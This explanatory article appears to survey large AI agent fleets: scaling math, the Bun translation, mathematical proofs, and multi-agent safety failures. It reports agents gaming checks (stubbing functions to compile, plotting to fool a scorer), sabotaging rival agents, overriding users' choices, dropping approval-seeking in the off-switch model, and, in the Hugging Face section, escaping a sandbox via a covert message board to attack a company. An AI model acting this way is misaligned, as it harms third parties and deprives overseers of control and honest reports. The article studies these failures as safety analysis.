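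None of the new code worked at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the harness grouped by package and divided among 64 agents. Sumner had asked for all the packages to compile, and some agents achieved this by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. Others wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

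Next, the agents worked through the failing tests. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. By the time Sumner merged the new version, it passed every test on all six platforms, up from the 99.8% in Anthropic's announcement. On Linux alone, the tests made nearly 1.4 million comparisons. Sumner also confirmed that the tests were running and that nobody had deleted or disabled any. The tokens cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that the same work would have taken three engineers a year.

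Even so, the new version had 19 known regressions (faults that the old version didn't have), which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, a line that checked a result also added a file to a list. Zig always runs such a line, but Rust leaves it out of the version that users receive, so the feature worked in developers' builds and failed for some users. In another, an agent left a temporary value of 64 where the old code had used 2,048. This cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded.

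### Errors in the specification

A part can also meet its specification and still be wrong, because the specification is wrong. Bun's agents were supposed to reproduce the old program's behaviour, and they copied a mistake where the code went one place past the end of a list. Comparing the new code with the old could not reveal this error, since both had it.

A mathematical statement can have the same problem. Suppose someone mistyped the condition in Fermat's Last Theorem as "*n* is greater than 2 and less than 2". No number meets that condition, so the statement would be trivially true and Lean would accept a very short proof. To rule out mistakes like this, Anthropic's team used a separate tool to confirm that the statement the agents proved matched one in a reference file. People can also read the statement, since it is only one line long.

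Errors in intermediate statements matter less in a proof than in software. The Fermat agents proved only restricted versions of several famous theorems. This couldn't weaken the final result, because its statement doesn't mention those theorems and Lean had checked every step from the restricted versions to the final result. Software rarely has a goal that can be stated completely in one line. Its requirements are spread over many decisions, and a mistake in any of them can reach the user.

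In the bank-statement program, for example, the planner might write that refunds count as income. One worker follows this rule, another bases the tests on it, and the reviewers compare the code with it. The code passes every check, but the totals are wrong. Extra reviewers won't help unless one of them compares the rule with what the owner wanted. If a project has 20 shared decisions and each is right 98% of the time, the chance that all 20 are right is only 67%, however carefully the fleet checks the parts. An hour of a person's attention is therefore probably more useful on those 20 decisions than on a few of the thousands of files that depend on them.

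### When checking costs less than doing

Checking takes the least effort when a program can do it. Building and checking the whole Fermat proof takes just under six hours on one large computer, while writing it took dozens of agents 11 days. Bun's tests were also easy to run repeatedly, but only because people had spent years writing them. Voting at least triples the work, since a lead of three requires at least three replies for each step. Review by other agents falls in between, as Lin found at Cursor.

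The more a check costs, the less often it is worth running. Checking less often saves money on checks but means redoing longer stretches of work after an error. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability *e*, and a check that finds every error costs as much as *c* steps. For a cheap check, the best interval is about √(*c*/*e*) steps. If *e* is 0.001 and a check costs as much as ten steps, the fleet should check about every 100 steps, and checking and repairs together add about 22% to the cost. If a check costs as much as 1,000 steps, the best interval is about 620 steps, and the task costs nearly five times as much as the steps alone.

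Sometimes people can replace a laborious check with an easier one. Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, which checks the proof automatically, and programmers can compare a new version of a program with the old one. For other work, people can check a random sample. If someone reads 300 randomly chosen product descriptions out of 10,000 and finds no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% are wrong. A shop might accept the nearly 100 bad descriptions that could remain, but a single false step could invalidate a whole proof.

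Some work can't be checked quickly. A company may have to wait months to find out whether a new strategy works, and a fleet can't shorten the wait. A person has to read a novel to judge it, which takes almost seven hours for 100,000 words at 250 words a minute, however quickly a fleet drafted the book.

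## Whether a larger fleet solves harder problems or only works faster

A fleet that finishes a year's work in a day may only have done what one agent could have done in a year. It solves harder problems only if it can solve some that a single agent never would, however long it worked. People easily mistake speed for this ability because they don't run a single agent for a year to compare.

In *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, Chai (2026) simulates fleets working on tasks, each a random dependency graph whose deeper steps generally take longer. Chai scores each fleet on coverage, the share of steps it finishes, and on best score, the highest value among those steps. Translating a program requires full coverage, which a bigger fleet may reach sooner, while searching for a proof requires only one very good result.

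### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, then at least one of *N* independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

| Chance per attempt (*q*) | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
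| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts looks incapable of solving it, because someone who watched 20 attempts would have a 98% chance of seeing only failures. A fleet of 10,000 such agents would almost certainly produce a solution. A single agent could also find one by making the attempts in a row, so the fleet saves time. If each attempt took two hours, 1,000 of them would take a single agent 83 days. If the chance of success on each attempt is zero, neither the fleet nor the single agent will ever succeed.

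The formula also shows why returns diminish. Suppose an agent's success rate on a set of open problems ranges from one in ten attempts to one in a million, with a fifth of the problems in each of the five tenfold ranges between. Each tenfold increase in attempts then brings roughly another fifth of the problems within reach. Reaching the last fifth takes nine times as many additional attempts as reaching the other four combined.

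Copies of one model are also less independent than the formula assumes. Suppose a model has a 20% chance per attempt of solving each problem in half of a set, and no chance of solving the rest. Its average success rate is 10%, so the formula predicts that 100 attempts would solve practically every problem, but they would solve only half.

Repeated attempts help only if there is a way to recognise the right answer. If 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of solving a problem, they produce about ten right answers and 990 wrong ones. A check that accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones leaves about ten of each, so an accepted answer picked at random is right about half the time. On a harder problem, where each agent has a 0.1% chance, the same check leaves about ten wrong answers for every right one. A larger fleet doesn't improve that ratio, since it adds right and wrong answers in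 the same proportion. Mathematics is unusually well suited to this use of a fleet because the proof checker Lean accepts essentially no false proofs.

### A game no single agent cleared

Agents that communicate can do much better than the formula predicts. In Park and colleagues' trials of puzzle games, a single agent failed all 64 attempts to clear the game LP85, while teams of five communicating agents cleared it in 13 of 20 attempts.

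A single agent might still clear the game occasionally, since 64 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4.6%. Even at that rate, the chance that at least one of five separate agents succeeds would be only 21%, and it would take about 22 agents to raise it to 65%.

A made-up example shows how sharing could do this. Suppose a game has six levels and an agent has a 30% chance of working out each one. A lone agent clears all six 0.07% of the time, and at least one of five separate agents does so 0.4% of the time. If the five share every discovery, only one of them has to work out each level, and the team clears the game 33% of the time. Matching that would take about 550 separate agents.

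However, a single agent allowed five tries at each level would also succeed 33% of the time. The benefit comes from keeping each success and building on it, which doesn't strictly require more than one agent. Park and colleagues compared their teams with separate agents that each had the usual limit on actions, not with one agent that had five times the limit. LP85 is therefore good evidence that communicating agents beat separate ones, but weak evidence that they can do things that no single agent could.

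The teams produced nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of separate agents, but matching their success by adding more separate agents would have taken 3.8 to 4.9 times as many tokens as the teams used. On small budgets, up to about 400,000 tokens per agent, separate agents did better.

Communication also helped on a longer research task. Four agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had 96 hours to write the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. Their best program was 1,957 bytes. The best program from independent agents was 3,160 bytes, and the best by a human was 2,461 bytes.

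A better model can matter more than a larger fleet. Teams of five agents cleared 8.0% of the games on average, compared with less than 1% for a single agent. But Park and colleagues note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra succeed easily on the same games.

### More agents or more computing

Many comparisons let the team use more computing than the single agent, so they can't show whether the extra agents or the extra computing made the difference. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* gives the example of an Anthropic research system that scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on an internal test but used 3.75 times as many tokens. Epoch AI attributes many such improvements to the additional tokens.

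Spending the same money on a single agent might have worked as well. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding benchmark, each alone and as a team, at medium and maximum reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons while it works. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and the difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four comparisons, Sol at medium effort. Vals AI suggests considering higher effort before paying for a team.

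How far a single agent can get this way depends on the model. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes models that improve only up to the amount of computing they used per task in training from models that keep improving beyond it. Some recent models are of the second kind. If a lone agent kept improving for as long as it ran, a fleet would only be faster. A fleet can solve problems that a lone agent can't if the lone agent stops improving, perhaps because its context fills up or it keeps pursuing a bad idea, while the fleet continues to make progress.

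### A search for software vulnerabilities

Anthropic reported in August 2026 on a task that divides easily. Forty-five agents looked for vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) in 15 open-source projects. They had identical instructions and reviewed each other's findings on a shared forum. A separate agent made the final decision on each finding. For comparison, independent agents each searched an assigned section of code.

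| Agents running on Mythos Preview | Coordinating | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per vulnerability | About 100,000 | About 310,000 |

Within the projects' core code, where the independent agents had been told to look, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable in tokens per vulnerability. Coordination looks three times as efficient overall, but roughly half of the 266 vulnerabilities were outside that code. The coordinating agents benefited from being free to search wherever flaws seemed easiest to find, and the independent agents might have benefited from the same freedom.

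Both methods found only 12 of the same vulnerabilities, so the coordinating fleet missed nine of the 21 that the independent agents found. These counts don't show whether the coordinating fleet found harder ones. It kept finding new vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate throughout the run, and its agents built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic expects such specialisation to become more valuable than uncoordinated searching. The choice of model again made a large difference, as the coordinating fleet found only 41 vulnerabilities when it ran on Opus 4.8.

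### Naam's argument

Ramez Naam, a futurist, argues that more agents mostly provide speed. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is responding to forecasts of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. The argument has roughly five steps:

1. Many of these forecasts rely on enormous numbers of AI researchers working in parallel.
2. Solving problems faster is different from solving harder ones.
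3. In experiments, the gain on harder problems shrinks very quickly as agents are added, and may stop altogether.
4. Self-sustaining improvement might require repeated conceptual breakthroughs.
5. So unless agents get much better at working in parallel, even billions of copies of today's models are unlikely to produce those breakthroughs.

Naam's argument depends mostly on its third step, in which he compares curves from experiments with the curves that forecasts assume. He plots them first for up to 100 agents, then extrapolates to a billion. The second chart scales each curve so that its gain from one agent to ten equals 1. A curve that rises with the logarithm of the number of agents then reaches 2 at 100 agents and 9 at a billion, while one that rises with the square root reaches about 4 and 14,600. The two are easy to confuse in a small, noisy experiment, yet they imply very different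 futures. Naam acknowledges that there is less data than he would like and that the returns may change.

Test scores can also level off for reasons that have little to do with research. A success rate can't exceed 100%, and once a model has solved every problem it can in a fixed set, more attempts don't raise its score. A research field has a constant supply of new problems, including many that are only moderately hard.

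Naam argued in an earlier essay that useful work grows far more slowly than AI activity. At OpenAI, token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose by only about 60%. But experiments also need computing hardware, so a shortage of chips could explain the difference just as well as any weakness in the agents.

The economist Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, found the argument interesting but wasn't sure how much it mattered while the underlying models were still improving steadily. Naam's conclusion is about copies of today's models, so even if it is correct, it could soon be out of date.

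### Counting researchers in an economic model

Economists have modelled parallel research for decades. In 1995, Charles Jones proposed an equation for the rate at which researchers produce ideas:

new ideas per year = δ × L^λ × A^φ

Here *L* is the number of researchers, *A* is the stock of existing ideas, φ describes whether existing ideas make new ones easier or harder to find, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's discoveries, which economists call stepping on toes. If the equation is applied to a fleet, *N* agents would count as *N*^λ researchers.

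| λ | 100 agents count as | 10,000 agents count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.3 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 25 | 631 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 1,585 |

At λ = 0.4, 10,000 agents achieve only as much as 100 would at λ = 0.8. A forecast of AI research can therefore depend heavily on λ, an exponent that nobody has measured in a fleet of that size.

Toby Ord, who proposed the half-life model of agents' success, has estimated λ from the performance of small teams (summarised in Clark 2026, *Import AI 475*). A team of four needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to perform equally well. Each member used half as many tokens as the single agent, so the team could in theory finish in half the time. The four agents thus counted as two, which corresponds to λ = 0.5. Ord found that using ten times as many agents had the same effect as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens, which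 puts λ at roughly 0.5 to 0.7. He had hoped for a lower value, which would have made an intelligence explosion less likely.

Jones and Naam are partly measuring different things, though their conclusions seem to conflict. Jones's equation treats a fleet as a larger research effort that produces the same kind of ideas at a higher rate. It has no term for an idea that no copy of the model could have. If better AI comes mainly from thousands of modest improvements, a high rate is enough, and λ is the number that matters. If progress depends on a few insights beyond the model's reach, Naam's question is the important one, and a high λ measured on ordinary tasks doesn't answer it.

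### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

The most impressive result from a fleet so far concerns the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach unlimited speed in a finite time. Viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, tends to prevent this.

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, and on several easier problems. It had a new model still in training and had heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems. Some groups looked for a proof and others for a disproof, which at most doubles the work compared with knowing in advance which one is possible.

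One of the easier problems was the same question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on it and proved that the motion can break down even if no outside force acts on the fluid. The researchers hadn't expected this result, and it convinced them that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem to pursue.

They then moved agents over from the other prize problems and gave them the Euler result. When a further trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it. They also had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gather insights to share between groups. The group that found the solution had received such insights. It had about 10,000 agents running at once and reached its proof about 88 hours after the effort began. The proof shows that a smooth force can drive a fluid from rest to a breakdown. Translating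 the proof into Lean took another 17 hours.

The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion tokens and 2.7 million messages, or 13 million tokens and 270 messages per agent if 10,000 agents shared them equally. At 100 tokens a second, a single agent would need 41 years to write all 130 billion tokens. A hundred agents would need five months, and a thousand about two weeks. The work was therefore impractical for one agent but practical for a much smaller fleet.

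OpenAI reports no attempt with fewer agents, so it is unknown whether the problem needed 10,000. A hundred agents with the Euler result and the better model might have solved it in the same 88 hours, or in a month, or never. If the proof depended on one agent having an idea that only one in 10,000 would have, a fleet of 100 would have had about a 1% chance in the same time. If it depended on dividing a long argument into many pieces, 100 agents would probably still have succeeded, but more slowly. If the Euler result was the main obstacle, 100 agents had already overcome it.

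According to Quanta Magazine, the agents also relied heavily on an earlier strategy by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The two mathematicians had combined an infinite sequence of smooth solutions into one that breaks down. Their remaining difficulty was that the combined force wasn't smooth enough. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who are in a dispute with OpenAI over credit, built on the same strategy. After almost a year of work with Claude and Codex, they had a proof that the Euler equations can break down when a force acts on the fluid. Expert guidance may therefore replace part of a very large fleet, at least on related problems.

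### Runs that would separate the causes

The Navier–Stokes effort changed fleet size, total computing and model quality within a few days. To separate their effects, researchers would have to vary one at a time, with the same starting information and no new hints partway through.

| What to vary | What to keep the same |
|---|---|
| Number of agents | Model, total tokens |
| Total tokens | Model, number of agents |
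| Model | Number of agents, total tokens |
| Whether agents communicate | Model, number of agents, total tokens |

The first comparison has to run longer for the smaller fleet, which takes more time to use the same number of tokens. If 1,000 agents use up the token budget in one hour, ten agents need 100 hours. Stopping both fleets after an hour would measure only speed.

It would also take many runs, since one success could be luck. Distinguishing a fleet that succeeds half the time from one that succeeds 80% of the time takes about 40 runs of each. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all its problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million, and 80 runs of that size would cost $520 million. Using problems that need a hundredth as many tokens would cut the total to about $5 million.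 The problems should be ones that a single agent rarely or never solves, with answers that a program can check and that the model can't have seen in training.

A single agent compared with a fleet should get the same total number of tokens, enough time to use them, and a harness that saves its progress. If it eventually solves the same problems, the fleet only works faster. If its success rate levels off well below the fleet's, the fleet can solve problems that one agent could not solve with more time.

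## Failures that arise between agents

Companies mostly test their agents one at a time, but agents that behave well alone may not behave well in a fleet. As of August 2026, Anderson knew of few multi-agent tests in the safety documents that AI companies had published with their models (*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*). There were some basic ones for Claude Opus 5, and one called Vending Bench Arena, in which agents compete in business.

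The conclusion holds for some properties. If no agent has the password to a database, for example, the fleet doesn't have it either. But the conclusion fails when the result depends on how the agents' actions combine. Agents may all make the same mistake, keep a vital fact to themselves, work against each other, or cooperate on something nobody asked for.

### A thousand agents, ten opinions

A correlated failure happens when many agents make the same mistake because they share a model, a prompt or a source. Suppose *N* agents estimate the same quantity, and the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. If each estimate has variance σ², the average of all the estimates has variance σ²(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)/*N*. The average is therefore only as accurate as it would be with this many independent agents:

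effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For 1,000 agents with ρ = 0.1, the effective number is 1,000/100.9, or about 9.9. The formula has the same form as Amdahl's law, with the correlation in place of the serial share, so the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ.

| Correlation | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | 10,000 agents | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
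| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Correlated errors make voting much less reliable. Suppose agents running on the same model answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 80% of the time on nine-tenths of them. On the remaining tenth, the model has a misconception, and each agent is right only 35% of the time. The correlation between their errors is then about 0.1. A majority of 11 agents would be right on about 90% of all the questions, and so would a majority of 1,000. The larger group would get nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the others wrong, with about 650 agents agreeing on each wrong answer. If errors were independent, a majority of 1,000 agents with the same average accuracy would almost never be wrong. A lead of three votes was enough in the million-step puzzle partly because most of the errors were random slips.

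Cross-checking has the same weakness. If three reviewers each miss 20% of faults independently, all three miss only 0.8%. But if the reviewers are copies of one model, and 15% of faults are of a kind it never detects, they will miss at least 15% however many copies there are.

The value of 0.1 is an illustration, and using a single number for all errors is a simplification. The correlation is probably close to zero for typing errors and close to one for errors caused by a false statement in a document that every agent has read.

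### Agents that act alike

An agent's behaviour depends on its model, harness and context. In a fleet, all three may be nearly the same, so agents can independently make the same choices. Anthropic reports that in an early version of its fantasy-game experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment and 18 of them named their branch (a separate line of changes to the code) "mvp-game-loop". It also reports that in a writing workshop, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject.

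A harness can easily prevent duplicate names by giving each agent a number. The same tendency does more damage when agents compete for something scarce. In another experiment, agents that could not coordinate had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. They set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117. Sending requests more often would have helped a single agent if the others had not done the same. A limit on each agent's requests would probably have prevented the flood. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on such rules, but says this depends on how willing the model is to cooperate.

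Agents can also become alike by watching each other. In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) simulated groups of up to 1,000 agents choosing between two meaningless options. Each agent started with a random option. The researchers then picked one agent at a time, showed it the other agents' current choices and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and no instruction to agree.

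For nearly every model, the chance that an agent chose the first option followed the same curve:

P = ½(1 + tanh(βm))

Here *m* is the first option's share of the group minus the second's, and β, the "majority force", measures how strongly agents follow the majority. Suppose 60% of the group favours the first option, so *m* is 0.2. With β = 1, an agent chooses that option about 60% of the time, and the lead stays roughly the same. With β = 3, it does so 77% of the time, and the lead grows.

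Complete agreement takes a stronger force, because a single agent changing its mind breaks it. In a unanimous group, an agent changes its mind with a probability of about e^(−2β). β has to be above roughly (ln *N*)/2 for this to happen less than once in *N* choices, which means 3.5 for 1,000 agents. For most models, β also fell as the group grew. Llama 3 70B could agree in groups of up to about 30, GPT-4o up to about 80 and GPT-4 Turbo up to about 1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size tested.

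These models date from 2024 or earlier, and more capable models generally agreed in larger groups, so there may well be no practical limit on the size of group in which current models can agree. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that conformity alone could lead well-behaved agents into a stable state that is harmful overall. The experiment makes this plausible but didn't test it, since neither option was wrong and the agents had no other information. An agent with good evidence against the majority might not conform.

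### Facts that only one agent has

Agents might also agree on the wrong answer because they never properly discuss the fact that would change their minds. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates, Ann and Ben. All four know the same three good things about Ann. Ben has four good points, but each agent knows a different one of them. Every agent therefore sees three points for Ann and one for Ben, although Ben would win by four to three if they pooled what they know.

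Researchers who study human groups call this a hidden profile, and Anthropic used it to test agents. Groups of four discussed a choice between two options, such as candidates, investments or properties, and then voted. The facts that all four agents had favoured the worse option, while the facts that only one agent had favoured the better one. Anthropic ran 400 discussions for each model and counted how often a majority voted for the better option.

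| Arrangement | Chose the better option |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the facts | Nearly 100% |
| Four agents running on Mythos 5 | About 85% |
| Four agents running on any of the other models | 17% to 36% |

A coin toss for the whole group would have been right half the time. Single agents with all the facts almost always chose correctly, so poor reasoning didn't cause the failure. For the group to succeed, an agent has to recognise that something it knows is decisive and say so, and the others have to believe it despite an apparent consensus.

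Making agents more willing to believe each other would help here, but it could do harm when some agents give false reports. In a related experiment, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of agents running on Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed at about 85%. An agent needs to trust a lone dissenter that has evidence and distrust a lone source that keeps contradicting the others.

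Dividing a project constantly creates hidden profiles. In the bank-statement program, the worker assigned to the file reader might be the only agent that has seen a bank listing the same payment twice. If the other workers and the planner assume that each line is a separate payment, the program will overstate spending unless that worker reports the duplicate and the planner takes it into account.

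### Three instructions for one program

The agents in those experiments were working toward the same result, but Anthropic also tested agents with incompatible instructions, after seeing a similar situation in real use. Three agents running on the same model each had to translate a program on a shared computer into a different language. They started with no information about each other. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

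Translating a program is a harmless task that any of the agents could presumably have done alone without trouble. But with every model tested, agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other out of the computer and disguised their own code as another agent's.

Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups: force, where one agent locked out the others; withdrawal, where all but one gave up; a truce that all three accepted; and runs that never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

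In many of the truces, agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a person to step in. In some Mythos runs, though, one agent made peace only after locking out the others.

A truce can also leave the agents' users out of the decision. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a speed contest between the three languages. In one run, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents abandoned what their users had asked for. The users might have preferred to choose the language themselves.

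### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing cooperated without being asked to, escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether agents can find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

OpenAI traces the cooperation to May. Agents in training had access to a shared store of software packages, and some began leaving notes for each other in it. In one note, an agent asked whether any other agent had a certain file. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and staff discovered that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the store as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 5, after the store had crashed, another alert led OpenAI to take it offline. The incident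 response managers still didn't realise how significant the messages were. Testing resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had built a new message board.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, covers the following days. About 1,200 agents used the board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which peaked between July 11 and 13. They ran code on 41 of the company's servers and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI.

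Many of the agents had an impossible task. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the way the test requires. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and thought the scoring system would check their records and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI wasn't using such a check. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around a check that apparently didn't exist, a large-scale correlated failure caused by a shared false belief.

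The agents also organised themselves much as a designed fleet would. One agent with an unusually large budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and became a planner. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the board's total while it was active, and agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Agents adopted words such as "owner", "hold" and "veto" to avoid getting in each other's way. Some risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to get information for the rest.

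It isn't clear how much the agents influenced each other. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing the same. But Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so those on it may have needed little persuasion. Only a few percent of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the board. More than half of those that did went on to join the attack, which could be because they influenced each other or because the agents that found the board were already inclined to cheat. METR examined the agents' reasoning and found that the reason they gave most often for joining was to learn how the scoring worked, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

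Training may also have played a part. Anderson reports that OpenAI blames some of the behaviour on having trained agents to work under a planner, which taught them to defer to other agents. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving two groups of similar agents the same impossible tasks in a sealed environment, with a message board for only one group, and comparing how far each group goes.

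The board made the agents more capable. They used discoveries that others had posted, and METR concludes that they reached milestones none could have reached alone. Testing a single agent would not have revealed this. Anderson knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop what was happening.

OpenAI ran these tests without the monitoring system that reviews agents' actions in its products or the filters that block dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. Some security alarms on the company's own network still worked and produced the alerts in June and July, but OpenAI did not learn of the attack until about a week after it happened. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to trace the attack to its own agents.

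OpenAI says the safeguards in its products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. METR didn't investigate this but thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The incident is therefore good evidence that agents can form a fleet nobody intended, but we can't infer much from it about how often this would happen under normal monitoring. The models were also unusual, since about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

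METR's investigators had around 1,300 very long records to study, so they relied heavily on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators checked what they could by hand but couldn't rule out that parts of the analysis were misleading.

### Agents that stop asking permission

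Researchers call an agent corrigible if it prefers to let a person approve or stop its action. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that agents that are each corrigible alone can fail to be corrigible together, even when they all want what is best for the same person.

In their model, an agent can act without permission, ask a person first, or switch itself off. The agent is unsure how good the action would be. The person knows but sometimes chooses badly, so asking can prevent a mistake or cause one. Suppose the agent's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how erratic the person is (this β is not the majority force). The agent then prefers to ask when μ is between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β). With σ and β both equal to 1, that means between −0.5 and 0.5.

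Suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm. Each expects a value of 0.48 if only its own campaign runs and −0.48 if only the other's runs. If both run, the firm gives 40% of its budget to the first and 60% to the second. The table shows what each agent expects from every combination of choices, with the first agent's value first.

| | Second agent launches | Second agent asks | Second agent scraps |
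|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **First agent asks** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **First agent scraps** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other campaign is scrapped, each agent prefers to ask permission, with an expected value of 0.49 instead of 0.48, so each is correctable alone. But if both are asking, the first agent can raise its expected value from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching without permission, because this removes the risk that the manager will approve only the other campaign, which the agent considers harmful. The second agent then does better by launching too, with 0.10 instead of 0.03. After that, neither gains by changing its decision, so both campaigns go ahead without approval, and both agents expect a worse result than if they had both asked.

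The numbers in this example are close, and the agents only slightly prefer asking to begin with, but the problem is more general. Agrawal and colleagues prove that correctable agents stay correctable together if the value of both actions is simply the sum of their separate values. If the combination is worth even slightly more or less than the sum, some agents near the limit stop asking. For example, an agent that values its own action at 0.4 is within the limit of 0.5. If acting together adds 0.15, its contribution rises to 0.55 and it no longer asks when it expects the other to act. Dividing a fleet's project into parts that barely affect each other should therefore make the agents easier to correct as well as to coordinate.

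In the model, agents choose simultaneously, can't communicate, and can each override the manager. Many harnesses prevent such overrides by blocking certain actions until a person approves them. Language models also don't calculate expected values as the agents in the model do. The result therefore shows that the inference from one agent to many is invalid, but not how often it would fail in real fleets.

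### Organisations that behave worse than one agent

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared real models working alone and in teams. In each of its 12 tasks, an agent could get better results for a business by behaving less ethically. In ten tasks, based on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies, a consultancy had to write a proposal for a client. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits. In the real case, a lender had pursued them by discriminating against borrowers. The remaining two tasks involved software. One was to recommend news articles that would attract the most views, when false articles tended to attract more. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while keeping costs down.

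With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher than single agents on the business goals but lower on following Anthropic's published principles for its models. Another model graded the proposals on those principles, so people also rated 74 of them without knowing which came from teams. The average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.72 for single agents and 0.38 for teams. Single agents refused to write a proposal more often, but this explained only 22% of the gap in the grading model's scores.

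Dividing the work seems to have caused much of the problem. Agents with a broad role raised ethical concerns, while those with a narrow role, such as financial projections, did their part without raising any. When an agent objected, others ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it, which made the team less likely to refuse the client's request. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a method that would recommend as much misinformation as possible. Its reviewer had written a more balanced method but approved the proposal.

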